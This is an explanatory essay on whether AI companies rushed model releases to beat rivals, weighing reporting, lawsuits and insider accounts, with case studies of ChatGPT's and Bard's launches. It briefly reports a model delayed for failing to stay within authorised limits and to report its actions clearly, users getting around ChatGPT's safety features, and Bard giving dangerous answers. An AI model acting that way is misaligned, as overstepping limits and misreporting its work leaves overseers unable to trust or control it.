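# Why AI companies released models when they did: evidence from reporting, lawsuits and insiders

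## What would show that a release was timed against a rival

Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta build the large AI models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. They release new versions many times a year, often close to a rival's launch. Customers and investors compare each new model with whichever came out last, so a company has reason to care when its rivals release theirs. Since late 2022, reporters, plaintiffs and former employees have accused several of these companies of rushing out a model because of a competitor. Some accusations are backed by documents or testimony, but others rest on little more than two release dates being close together.

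On 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech. Google I/O, the yearly developer conference where Google announces AI products, opened the next day. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Announces GPT-4o* (2024), published on launch day, called the timing "undoubtedly not a coincidence", but the only grounds it gave were the dates and OpenAI's backing from Microsoft, a Google competitor. Metz and Ghaffary's *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* (2024) noted that the conference was a day away and offered no motive. Malik's *How OpenAI Stole Google's Thunder* (2024) described an effect on Google, which a launch can have whether or not anyone planned it. The dates alone don't show why OpenAI chose 13 May.

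### How often dates coincide by chance

Suppose a company makes 12 notable launches a year on days picked at random, and a rival holds one event. A launch falls within a day of the event if it comes the day before, the same day or the day after, which is 3 days out of 365. The chance that all 12 launches miss that window is (1 − 3/365)^12, so the chance that at least one lands in it is

1 − (1 − 3/365)^12 ≈ 0.094,

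or about 9%. Over ten such events one should expect about one coincidence, and the chance of seeing at least one is 63%.

Twelve launches a year is realistic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025, 12 from Google and 7 from Anthropic. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over eight years, an average of just under 12 per company per year. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, the chance for a single event rises to about 15%.

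The calculation also understates the chance of a coincidence, because companies mostly launch on working days. Google I/O opened on a Tuesday in 2024, so all three days of the window were working days. With about 261 working days in a year, the chance rises from 9% to 13%.

A much larger correction applies when the observer picks the rival afterwards. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025, 76 of them from organisations other than OpenAI. If those 76 had been released at random over the year, any given day would have had a 47% chance of falling within a day of at least one of them. Someone who starts from an OpenAI launch and looks for a competitor's release within a day of it would therefore find one by chance about half the time.

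The result also depends on what counts as a launch. In early October 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who runs core products at OpenAI, promised that for 28 days the company would either ship something new every day or reset users' quotas (梁, 2026, *你放假，AI在进化*). If every such item counts, a rival event in those four weeks would almost inevitably coincide with an OpenAI launch.

More elaborate statistics have the same problem. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines 30 frontier versions, meaning releases at the leading edge of capability. Eight were Anthropic's, released a median of one week after a rival's frontier release. The paper treats part of this pattern as the leader's response to its rivals, which may be right. But if rivals' releases arrived at random at a rate of 36 a year, the median gap would be a week even with no response, so the figure means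 little until someone compares it with how often rivals were releasing frontier models.

The same paper contains a mathematical model of the release race. Where the model has a stable solution, the two firms never release in the same month, even though each is always reacting to the other. If a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 percent of annual revenue, each firm releases one to two months after the other. If it costs 4 to 6 percent, the gap is five to six months. A real reaction could easily come two months after the release that prompted it, and a search for launches a day apart would miss it.

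### Four claims, and a date that nobody observes

People who say that a company "rushed" a model because of a competitor are usually making four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the release date moved, that a rival was the reason, that the company shortened testing as a result, and that harm followed.

To show that a company moved a release date, one needs the actual date and a planned date set before the rival's news. Showing why the date moved is harder, and requires an account from someone involved in the decision or a message from around the time the company made it. An earlier launch doesn't prove that the company shortened testing, because it may have already finished testing, dropped a feature, or assigned more people to the work. Evidence of shortened testing would come from comparing the test plans before and after the change. To show harm, one needs evidence of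 a particular injury, and reason to think that the missing test would have found the fault and that the company would have acted on it.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A company can cut testing to have something to show at its own conference, even if no rival is about to release a model. It can also hurry a release without doing any damage. Confidence in the whole story should therefore be well below confidence in any one part. If the first claim is 70% likely, and each later claim is 70% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is only 24%.

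A *reactive release* is one whose date the company chose or changed because of a rival's actual or expected release. A company that could launch on any day in a given fortnight and picks the day before a competitor's conference has made a reactive release, even if it did not rush the work.

The *counterfactual date* is when the company would have released the model had the rival done nothing. The gap between that date and the actual release date measures how much the rival affected the timing. If the company released two days early, testing probably went on much as planned, but a release two months early raises serious questions about what the company skipped. A rival can also delay a release, as when a company sees a competitor's better model and holds its own back for more work.

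Nobody can observe when a company would have released a model if its rival had not made an announcement. The closest substitute is the company's schedule from before the announcement, but software schedules slip, so a planned date of 1 June does not prove that the company would have launched then.

Timing against a rival is harder to show if companies hold finished models in reserve. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a near-frontier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and Google also released new models. Some commentators guessed that American companies keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, finds the sequence consistent with that strategy but adds that "no public evidence confirms it". If such a reserve exists, the date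 a model would have come out without the rival's release depends on commercial plans and hardly at all on engineering, so training and testing records would not reveal it.

### Ordinary reasons why dates move

The simplest reason to change a release date is that the model is not ready. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but postponed it just before its developer conference on 29 September. 梁 reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the delay was because the model had missed internal thresholds for staying within its authorised limits and for telling users clearly what it had done.

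Governments can also affect release dates. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the request of the US government, which worried about misuse, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that the public launch would be on Thursday. On Wednesday, Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.5, a competitor's leading model, would also be released publicly. Someone who knew only the dates would see two rivals launching a day apart and suspect both of timing their releases against each other. The government's request explains why OpenAI launched in July rather than June, but it doesn't explain Musk's timing. He could have been reacting to OpenAI's announcement.

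A company that expects to run short of servers has good reason to delay a release. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity, as Taboga notes. GovAI's researchers examined 68 cases in which a company delayed or withheld a model in the EU or the UK. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine to other factors, including limited computing power, missing language support and unfinished products. They call these attributions tentative because they too had to work from public sources. Their study compares regions, so it offers little evidence of why a company chose its first launch date anywhere, but the same causes could affect that date.

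A conference fixes a release date months ahead, because the company has to book a hall and invite people. Leaks can bring a date forward, because a company gains less by waiting once outsiders are already trying its model. Metz and Ghaffary reported that an unidentified chatbot had appeared on a public benchmarking site before the GPT-4o launch and set off weeks of speculation. They do not suggest that this moved OpenAI's date.

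Companies can also release models close together because they share a calendar. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a cluster of releases around the Lunar New Year of 2026, when Chinese users are especially active online. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 on 16 February, ByteDance launched Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu AI presented GLM-5. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in the same six weeks. The paper explains that each company launches in the holiday window because it expects the others to. That would make these releases reactive in a weak sense. But the large audience is reason enough to launch at a holiday, and a company with no competitors might pick the same week.

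### Who produces the evidence, and why

Most claims about motive begin with anonymous reporting. An employee may talk to a reporter because of safety concerns or a grudge, an investor may want to move a share price, and a company may authorise a "leak" that makes it look fast or careful. The outlet also gains readers from a story about a race. Readers cannot tell how involved a source was in the decision, or whether three sources all heard the same person's opinion at one meeting.

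A good example is a Reuters story that ran in The Straits Times as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). On 19 September 2026, Reuters cited three unnamed sources who said Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic declined to comment. Three days later it released Claude Opus 5.5, and within hours OpenAI released two cheaper versions of its flagship, as Nolan (2026) reported with Emily Forlini in *What AI slowdown?*

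The Reuters story is decent evidence that Anthropic had a rival in mind, but very weak evidence that it moved a release date. The sources described the motive before the launch, so they were not inferring it afterwards from the timing. But Reuters reported that Anthropic was "considering" a release, not that it had changed a date, and gave no earlier date from which it might have moved. Reuters also did not name the model, so it is an inference that the sources meant Opus 5.5. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a second motive for a launch that autumn. The only evidence on testing is Anthropic's own statement that Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing to date and that outside groups had evaluated it.

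It also doesn't show which company, if either, was responding to the other on 22 September. The two companies launched on the same day again on 7 October, when OpenAI added a new interface to GPT-6 and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 (吕, 2026, *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新*). Anthropic had already told customers in September to expect Haiku 5.5 "over the coming weeks".

**Public statements** by executives are addressed to customers, investors, regulators and possible recruits all at once. An executive may boast of a quick answer to a competitor, or deny that competitors matter. Statements that damage the speaker's interests, such as an admission that a rival forced a date, deserve more weight, but the damage is not always real. OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed its safety thresholds looks damaging, yet 梁 reports that some bank analysts considered the delay shrewd business for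 a company with large corporate and government clients to reassure.

A **complaint** is the document that opens a lawsuit. It states what the plaintiff alleges and is not itself evidence. The plaintiff wants damages or a settlement, so the lawyers have every reason to describe the company's conduct as harshly as the rules permit. Those rules are loose at the start of a case. Under the standard test, repeated in the federal order in *Grigson v. Lopez* (2024), the alleged facts must make the claim plausible. "Plausibility does not mean probability", although a "sheer possibility" is too little.

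Complaints often allege facts "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff has no first-hand knowledge but has information that leads them to think the allegation is true. Courts allow this because someone who sues over a product launch did not attend the company's meetings and usually cannot demand its schedule until the lawsuit is under way. Without the rule, a company could defeat a suit by keeping its records private. The California judge Murillo (2022) applied the rule in an assault case, where only the defendant knew whether he was the attacker, and cited precedent that such allegations are proper when the matter lies "peculiarly within the knowledge of the defendants".

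The permission to allege facts on information and belief has limits. Weil (2022), on a blog about drug and medical-device litigation, describes a suit over a ventilator in which the plaintiff alleged on this basis that a doctor had received an inadequate user guide. The defendants objected that the facts were not peculiarly within their knowledge and that the complaint gave no grounds for the belief. Such allegations also don't serve as proof later in a case. The California Courts of Appeal (1987) accepted as a general rule that facts alleged this way are hearsay and amount to a failure of proof.

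A plaintiff may read in a newspaper that a company cut its safety tests to release a model before a competitor, and then allege the same thing on information and belief. The article and the complaint then count as only one source. But a complaint can lead to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions.

**Sworn testimony** is given under oath, in court or in a recorded deposition, and witnesses can be punished for lying. The other side's lawyers can ask witnesses how they know what they claim, while readers of an anonymous quotation can't question its source. Witnesses may still be biased, for example because they own shares in the company or left it on bad terms. They often testify years after the events, and lawyers may ask little about a release date if it isn't central to the case. Even an honest witness may be repeating rumors they heard at work.

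**Internal documents** (emails, chat messages, schedules and test plans) are useful because people wrote them at the time and mostly not for outsiders. They are the most likely evidence to reveal when the company would have released the model without the rival, since two dated versions of a schedule can show a change that no witness remembers accurately. But the people who leak or publish them choose the excerpts. A manager may also mention a competitor to get tired engineers to work faster, even though the release date was set weeks earlier. A message proposing an earlier launch shows only that somebody proposed it, and the reply rejecting the idea may be missing.

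### Weighing one report against another

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the initial odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the updated odds.

In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts with odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, that a company moved a launch because of a rival. A newspaper then reports, from an anonymous source, that it did. The observer thinks such a report would appear in 40% of the cases where the claim is true and in 10% of the cases where it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4, so the odds rise to 4 to 3, or 57%. If a second newspaper runs the same account from the same source, the odds stay at 4 to 3, because once the source has talked, the second article is about equally likely whether the source was right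 or wrong. *Independent corroboration* is support from a second source that does not rest on the first. If a second person with separate knowledge had confirmed the account with equal strength, the odds would have risen to 16 to 3, or 84%.

A launch date close to a rival's event can be useful evidence of deliberate timing. Suppose a company with 12 launches a year was determined to upstage one particular event and was certain to manage a launch within a day of it. Chance alone would produce that coincidence 9% of the time, so it is between 10 and 11 times as likely if the company was timing its launch. This likelihood ratio holds only if the observer named the event in advance. With 76 competing releases to choose from, chance produces a match 47% of the time and the ratio drops to about 2. A shared holiday or conference season lowers it further. The coincidence is almost no evidence of whether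 the company shortened testing or whether anyone was harmed.

Disputed launches also leave more evidence than uneventful ones, because they lead to leaks, resignations and lawsuits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 launches were reactive, and that internal documents came to light for 5 of those 10 and for 5 of the other 90. Half of the documented launches would then be reactive, compared with a tenth of all launches. Lawsuits skew the record in another way, because people sue when something has gone wrong. The schedules of launches that ended badly therefore become public through lawsuits much more often than those of hurried launches that did no damage, and a reader of court files will tend to overestimate how often haste leads to harm.

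## ChatGPT, November 2022: a launch prompted by a rumour

For most of 2022, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, its most capable language model yet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that training finished in about August. The company planned to release the model in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Then, in mid-November, an executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks, using an older model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI launched ChatGPT thirteen days later, on 30 November. The New York Times reported this sequence in a February 2023 column, which Khaleej Times reprinted.

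The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which draws on interviews with four named members of the ChatGPT team, traces the project to WebGPT, an experimental tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. During 2022, some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant", while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a related project, a chat interface. Four people told Reuters, for a June 2026 report carried by Inside Retail, that officials had at one point considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

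The first of the four claims, that the launch date moved, therefore has good support. The Times's sources described the early-2023 plan only about two months after the launch. Two OpenAI researchers, Christina Kim and Liam Fedus, also told The Verge on the record that some colleagues had wanted to wait for a more polished product, and that the team had considered holding ChatGPT back until it could run on GPT-4. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched in March 2023, ChatGPT came out three to four months early.

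GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the rumour does not seem to have changed its release date. Instead, OpenAI released an extra product before it. Without the rumour, OpenAI would have waited to release its chatbots with GPT-4, as it had planned, and the first public version of ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, might never have come out.

### The accounts that blame a rival

The Times column of February 2023 relied on "three people with knowledge of the inner workings of OpenAI", who gave two reasons for the change of plan. Some top executives worried that rivals might upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4, and they also thought that quickly releasing a chatbot built on an old model would bring in feedback to improve the new one. The column did not name the rivals. OpenAI declined to comment.

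Karen Hao, a journalist who has long covered OpenAI, identified the rival as Anthropic in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic after leaving in late 2020. Hao found that OpenAI's leaders acted on a rumour about an Anthropic chatbot, and that Anthropic had no imminent release planned. She and Charlie Warzel had already written about the launch in The Atlantic in November 2023, drawing on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted at the time that research for the book had informed the article, so the two count as one investigation.

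Reuters published the most specific version in June 2026. Its four sources said that rumours of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI in mid-November and spurred Sam Altman, the chief executive, to tell staff to produce a chatbot as quickly as possible. One of them recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". This account has most of the details one would want, including a named rival, a named decision-maker and an earlier plan. But it appeared three and a half years after the event, in an article about the feud between Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Reporters writing about a feud tend to ask about it, and sources tend to remember the episodes that fit. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between the two men, and Schulman did not respond.

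Other publications add less evidence than one might expect from their number. The Verge's one line about competitors cites the Times. The Atlantic's third-anniversary article, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, reports that Altman hoped "to beat a competitor to market" and to see how ordinary people would use the technology, but the same magazine had published Hao's reporting two years before. The Times returned to the subject in *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Its reporters interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers and obtained corporate documents, according to the passage in New Savanna's *Cage match in valley 2* (2023). But the article covered several companies over a year, and we can't tell from the total how many of those interviewed knew anything about this decision.

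### Other motives

People who spoke on the record mostly gave reasons that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Brockman gave one in January 2023. Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that early testers did not know what to talk to the chatbot about, so OpenAI tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions instead. Those also ran into trouble, partly because the company lacked the right training data. Brockman described releasing the general chatbot as almost a last resort.

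Forbes published a similar story the following month, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn to concentrate on specialised alternatives. It reversed course in November after those alternatives "failed to catch on internally" and after public tools such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had started a boom in AI products. A company may not want to miss a boom, so this is a kind of competitive pressure, but it doesn't involve any particular rival's launch.

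Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC in December 2023 that the executive team had spent an entire meeting on whether to release ChatGPT. The company was short of computing capacity and saw itself as a supplier of tools to developers and businesses. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, Altman favoured "just trying it" because he thought there was something important and personal about exchanging text with a model. Kim and Fedus told The Verge that Altman and Schulman, who cast the deciding vote, both wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly.

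Brockman gave another reason in September 2026, when he told Stratechery that he had wanted OpenAI to get practice at running a language model for large numbers of users, so that its systems would be ready for GPT-4. He did not mention a competitor, but this is weak evidence that competition played no part, because the interviewer had asked whether he expected ChatGPT to be so big, not why it was released in November.

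Most of these motives are compatible with the rumour. They explain why OpenAI might release a chatbot before GPT-4, but not why it did so on a two-week schedule. User feedback and practice with servers would have been nearly as useful from a launch in mid-December or early January. There were also reasons to wait. Meta had just withdrawn its own language model, Galactica, after three days of ridicule for generating false research, and the schedule included Thanksgiving, so the team cancelled its holiday plans. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that he would not have wanted to launch just before a holiday week if he had known how big the launch would be. A rumour that a competitor was about to act explains the hurry much better than a wish for feedback does.

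Fundraising might also explain the timing. OpenAI was raising a large round of investment when it launched ChatGPT, and Kahn observed that a cynic might connect the two. OpenAI called the timing coincidental. Kahn cited no insider who made the connection, and the overlap of dates alone is weaker evidence than there is for the rumour.

Lightcap's meeting is a harder problem for the rumour account because he placed it only "weeks before" the launch, which could mean mid-November or some time in October. If the executives were already debating a release before anyone heard the rumour about Anthropic, it may have settled an argument that Altman was winning anyway. Without the rumour, ChatGPT might then have come out in December or January, so the rumour would have brought the launch forward by weeks instead of months. Dated minutes of the meeting would be better evidence than another anonymous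 source.

The accounts also differ on who decided. Reuters's sources say Altman gave the order as soon as he heard the rumour. Kim and Fedus say Schulman made the final decision with about two weeks left in November. These accounts can both be true if Altman demanded a product quickly and Schulman then chose which one to release and when. According to the Times's second article, as summarised in Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), Altman approved the launch about two weeks beforehand, which fits either version.

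### Whether the sources overlap

Three news organisations or authors reached similar conclusions, but they may have relied on the same few sources. OpenAI had only about 375 employees in early 2023, and few of them can have known why the executives changed their minds. Even the board seems not to have known about the launch in advance. Márquez's *We Learned About ChatGPT on Twitter* reports that Helen Toner, then a director, later said the board learned of ChatGPT on Twitter.

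The Times and Reuters could easily have spoken to some of the same people. As a rough estimate, suppose 20 people knew the reason, and treat the Times's three sources and Reuters's four as random draws from those 20. Of the 4,845 ways to choose Reuters's four, 2,380 avoid the Times's three, so the chance of no overlap is about 49%. If only ten people knew, it falls to 17%. Real sources are not random draws, since someone who has talked to one reporter is more likely to talk to the next. Still, Reuters had one more source than the Times, so at least one of its sources was new unless the Times's later reporting or Hao's had already reached that person.

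The evidence would be weakened more if the sources all got their belief from the same place than if reporters had interviewed some of the same people. Most employees learned of the project when an executive announced it. If that executive said that a rival was about to launch, everyone in the room could later repeat it in good faith to different reporters. Their agreement would be good evidence of what the executive said, but much weaker evidence of Altman's motives. He had his own reasons to want the chatbot out, and may have found the threat of a competitor useful for overcoming colleagues' doubts.

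The Times column appeared in February 2023, before Anthropic had released its chatbot, Claude, and before ChatGPT's success had made OpenAI and Anthropic the industry's best-known rivals. Its sources therefore had less reason than later ones to attribute the launch to that rivalry, but they still mentioned fear of competitors. They were vague about which competitors, so the identification of Anthropic rests on reporting by Hao and Reuters. Fear of a rival probably contributed to the November date, but it is less certain that Anthropic was the only rival OpenAI feared. The evidence does not establish that ChatGPT would have waited until March without the rumour.

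### A reaction to something that did not happen

Hao's finding about Anthropic's plans changes what outsiders can learn from release dates. Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in early 2022 and later said it had kept the model from the public to do safety research. It launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT. This sequence is consistent with Hao's finding but doesn't prove it on its own, because Anthropic might have planned a December launch and changed its mind once ChatGPT appeared.

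If Hao is right, OpenAI rushed to beat a release that was not coming. ChatGPT would still count as a reactive release, because OpenAI was responding to a launch it expected. Someone who had only the release dates would miss this. They would see OpenAI release a chatbot in November and Anthropic follow a few months later, and would conclude that Anthropic had reacted to OpenAI. That may also be true, but OpenAI would have been the one reacting in November.

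ChatGPT came out during NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, where it soon dominated conversation. None of the insiders in these accounts gave the conference as a reason for the timing.

Statistical studies of the gaps between rivals' releases also miss responses to rumoured launches, because they can only detect responses to things that happened. They would record ChatGPT as an unprompted move by the leader. Launching first can even remove the evidence of what prompted the launch. If a rival plans to launch on 5 December, sees a competitor launch on 30 November and postpones by three months to improve its product, the competitor has reacted to a real plan that left no public trace.

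It may seem odd that an unconfirmed rumour could change the schedule of a company with a much better model nearly ready. The decision makes sense if going early looks cheap. Let *p* be the probability that the rival launches before the planned date, *L* the loss from being second and *C* the cost of going early. If an early launch would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when

*pL* > *C*.

When *L* is 20 times *C*, a rumour with a 6% chance of being right is enough to justify launching. OpenAI's staff had reason to think *C* was small. Much of the system already existed, and most people who answered an internal poll guessed ChatGPT would attract 10,000 to 50,000 users. The day before the launch, Brockman told staff to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider's summary of the Times.

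Those guesses are also some evidence against the rumour account, because people who expect a product to go almost unnoticed have little reason to panic about a competitor releasing one first. But the doubts and the push for release came from different people. Brockman told Kahn that he had not been sure ChatGPT would work, while Altman and Schulman pressed for an early launch. The Times's sources said the executives feared being upstaged before GPT-4 came out, so they may have been worried about GPT-4's debut, whatever they expected of ChatGPT.

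It is easy to claim that a company released a product in response to a rumour, and dates can't disprove the claim because the rumoured event may never have happened. So far, the evidence that OpenAI's leaders believed the rumour said to have prompted ChatGPT's launch consists of anonymous recollections. A message from mid-November 2022 reporting the rumour and proposing a launch date would settle much of the argument.

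### Testing and harm

Kim provides the strongest evidence on the third claim, that OpenAI shortened testing. She told The Verge that when the two-week sprint began, much of the system was built but nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities. The team therefore spent much of the sprint on red teaming, or trying to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses. OpenAI had tried the chatbot on people before then. The Verge mentions about 50 friends and family members, and Brockman recalled some 200 paid testers. By their accounts, though, those trials mainly showed whether people found the chatbot useful.

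On this account, the launch date limited red teaming to about two weeks. A March launch would have allowed several times as long, and OpenAI would probably have used some of the extra time. It released GPT-4 roughly half a year after training ended, though GPT-4 was also more capable and warranted more testing. There is no known test plan for ChatGPT from before the order, and there may never have been one, because OpenAI had put the chatbot aside in the autumn. Without a plan, nobody can tell whether the company dropped any tests.

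The Atlantic's 2023 article, as quoted by Willison, reports that many employees who were not directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not realise that the launch had happened. This suggests that OpenAI did not consult all of its safety staff, though some may have taken part, and it is compatible with the red teaming that Kim described. The Atlantic's later article adds that some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product, which is better evidence of internal disagreement than of any particular gap in the tests.

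The evidence is weakest for the fourth claim, harm. Users soon complained of false and biased answers, and some found ways around the safety features. More red teaming might have closed a few of those gaps, but none of these accounts identifies an injury that a longer test would have prevented. A delay would almost certainly have done little about false answers, because Turley was still calling them a problem two years later. The release also let OpenAI learn from public complaints, which it was using within weeks to make the answers less long-winded. The loudest early objection came from schools, several of which banned ChatGPT because pupils were using it to write their homework. More safety testing would not have prevented that, and the chatbots planned for March would have been even better at writing essays.

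## Google's Bard and Gemini: haste in one launch, delay in the next

Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on Monday 6 February 2023. On Tuesday Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Google held its own AI event on Wednesday. BGR's *Microsoft Announces Surprise Event For Tomorrow, One Day Before Google's AI Event* (2023) reports that Microsoft confirmed its event only minutes after Google announced Bard, which makes Microsoft's event look like a hurried reply.

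Microsoft had sent out invitations to its February 7 event the week before Google revealed Bard, so the event was not a response to Google's announcement. 9to5Google's *Following Google's Bard reveal, Microsoft confirms February 7 event* reported the timing of the invitations, citing The Verge. Microsoft's head of communications, Frank Shaw, ended his public confirmation of the event by wishing the journalists a safe journey, so they must already have made plans to travel.

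Google may have been responding to Microsoft, though. About 100 journalists and analysts attended the Bing presentation, according to Semafor, and it is hard to invite that many people without a competitor hearing of it. Google could have saved Bard for its Wednesday event, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced it in a blog post on Monday, before Microsoft had shown anything. But Pichai had promised on an earnings call the week before that Google would release its latest AI "very soon", according to *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023). An announcement was coming anyway, and Microsoft's plans probably moved it by a few days at most. Microsoft may also have picked Tuesday to get in ahead of Google's event. Settling that would require knowing which company set its date first.

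Google announced Bard in early February in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023), but opened it only to "trusted testers" and promised public access in the coming weeks. Public access began on 21 March. A company can announce a chatbot before it has the servers and safeguards needed for a public release, so a competitor's event can change the date of the announcement without changing the date of the release. The dates in early February are therefore poor evidence of whether Google hurried Bard itself.

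Announcing early still had a price. Bard made a factual error in Google's presentation that week, and the company lost $100 billion in market value afterwards, according to Fortune (2023). Employees complained on an internal forum, as Lev-Ram (2023) noted, citing CNBC. This does not seem to have put Google off. In mid-March it was eager to announce AI features for its office software before Microsoft could announce similar ones, according to Kahn (2023), in *GPT-4 debuts and Google beats Microsoft in race to add generative A.I.*

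### How Google decided to release Bard

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, an internal order to put the threat from ChatGPT first. Grant and Metz reported it in The New York Times that month, drawing on a memo and an audio recording. They wrote that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups, and that Google had reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May. CNBC found a second memo, with a request that one team "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". On 1 February, Fortune (2023) reported that Google had declined to confirm it was working on a public chatbot. The company announced one five days later.

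These documents are better evidence of motive than anyone has produced for ChatGPT's launch, because they were written at the time and concern a named competitor. Interviews also support this motive. In late January, six current and former employees of Google and Meta, some speaking anonymously, described pressure to move faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). They spoke before Bard's bad start, so it could not have affected their memories.

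Google set its May conference deadline for many products in response to ChatGPT, so Bard's release in March, about two months before the conference, doesn't show how much ChatGPT sped it up. Google had announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and then judged it too risky to release. By 2022 it had a more advanced one, LaMDA, but had not built it into any consumer product when ChatGPT came out. Google also had a financial reason to wait. More than 80% of its revenue came from advertising, as Grant and Metz pointed out, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. Without ChatGPT, Google might have waited another year or more, although nobody has published a schedule that would confirm this.

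Bard's launch therefore supports the first two of the four claims more clearly than ChatGPT's does. A competitor changed the release date, probably by many months.

Two investigations published in April 2023 cover the testing, and both draw on internal documents. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, also draws on 15 current and former employees of the two companies. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, a Bloomberg article reprinted by Insurance Journal, also draws on 18 current and former Google workers.

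Both describe pressure from the top. After ChatGPT came out, Google's chief lawyer, Kent Walker, met executives on a council that reviewed advanced technology. He told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and asked them to fast-track AI projects. This account comes from Jen Gennai, who ran the group that reviewed products against Google's AI principles. She described the meeting to her staff, and the Times reviewed a recording of her remarks. Her account of what Walker said is second-hand, but she attended the meeting and had no obvious reason to invent it.

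In December Gennai also told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety. She suggested that a score of "80, 85 percent, or something" on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch.

Shortly before the public launch, Google asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another asked how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have led to a crash, and a third thought its answers on scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee had written in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people, out of a workforce of well over 100,000, viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong. The view count doesn't show how many of them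 wanted to stop the launch.

In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation and recommended that Google block Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

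The two articles came out about two weeks apart and may share sources, so they are not clearly independent. Gennai's replies are more useful than another anonymous account would be, because she had good reason to deny the story but confirmed much of it. She agreed that her team had evaluated Bard, that she had changed the document and that the company went ahead. It is still disputed whether she weakened the warning or improved it, and comparing the two versions of the document would settle that.

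The reporting points more clearly to a lower standard for release than to shortened testing, which it doesn't quite establish. Google's reviewers finished their work and its leaders launched Bard anyway, apparently having decided that the public would forgive an "experiment". Google ran an internal trial and an evaluation, and took six weeks to go from trusted testers to the public. Some employees said the speed of development left too little time to study potential harms, but others thought the safety checks were sufficient and considered Bard safer than competing chatbots.

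Employees found dangerous answers before the launch, which also makes it easier to argue that any harm was avoidable. But neither investigation identifies anyone who was hurt by following Bard's advice. The best-documented damage is the fall in Google's share price after the February presentation, before the public could use Bard.

### Microsoft's boast, and what came out in court

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was open about wanting to provoke Google. "The race starts today," he said at the Bing event. That week he told The Verge that he hoped Google would want to show it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He was boasting about Microsoft's effect on Google, and did not say that anything Google had done determined when Bing would launch.

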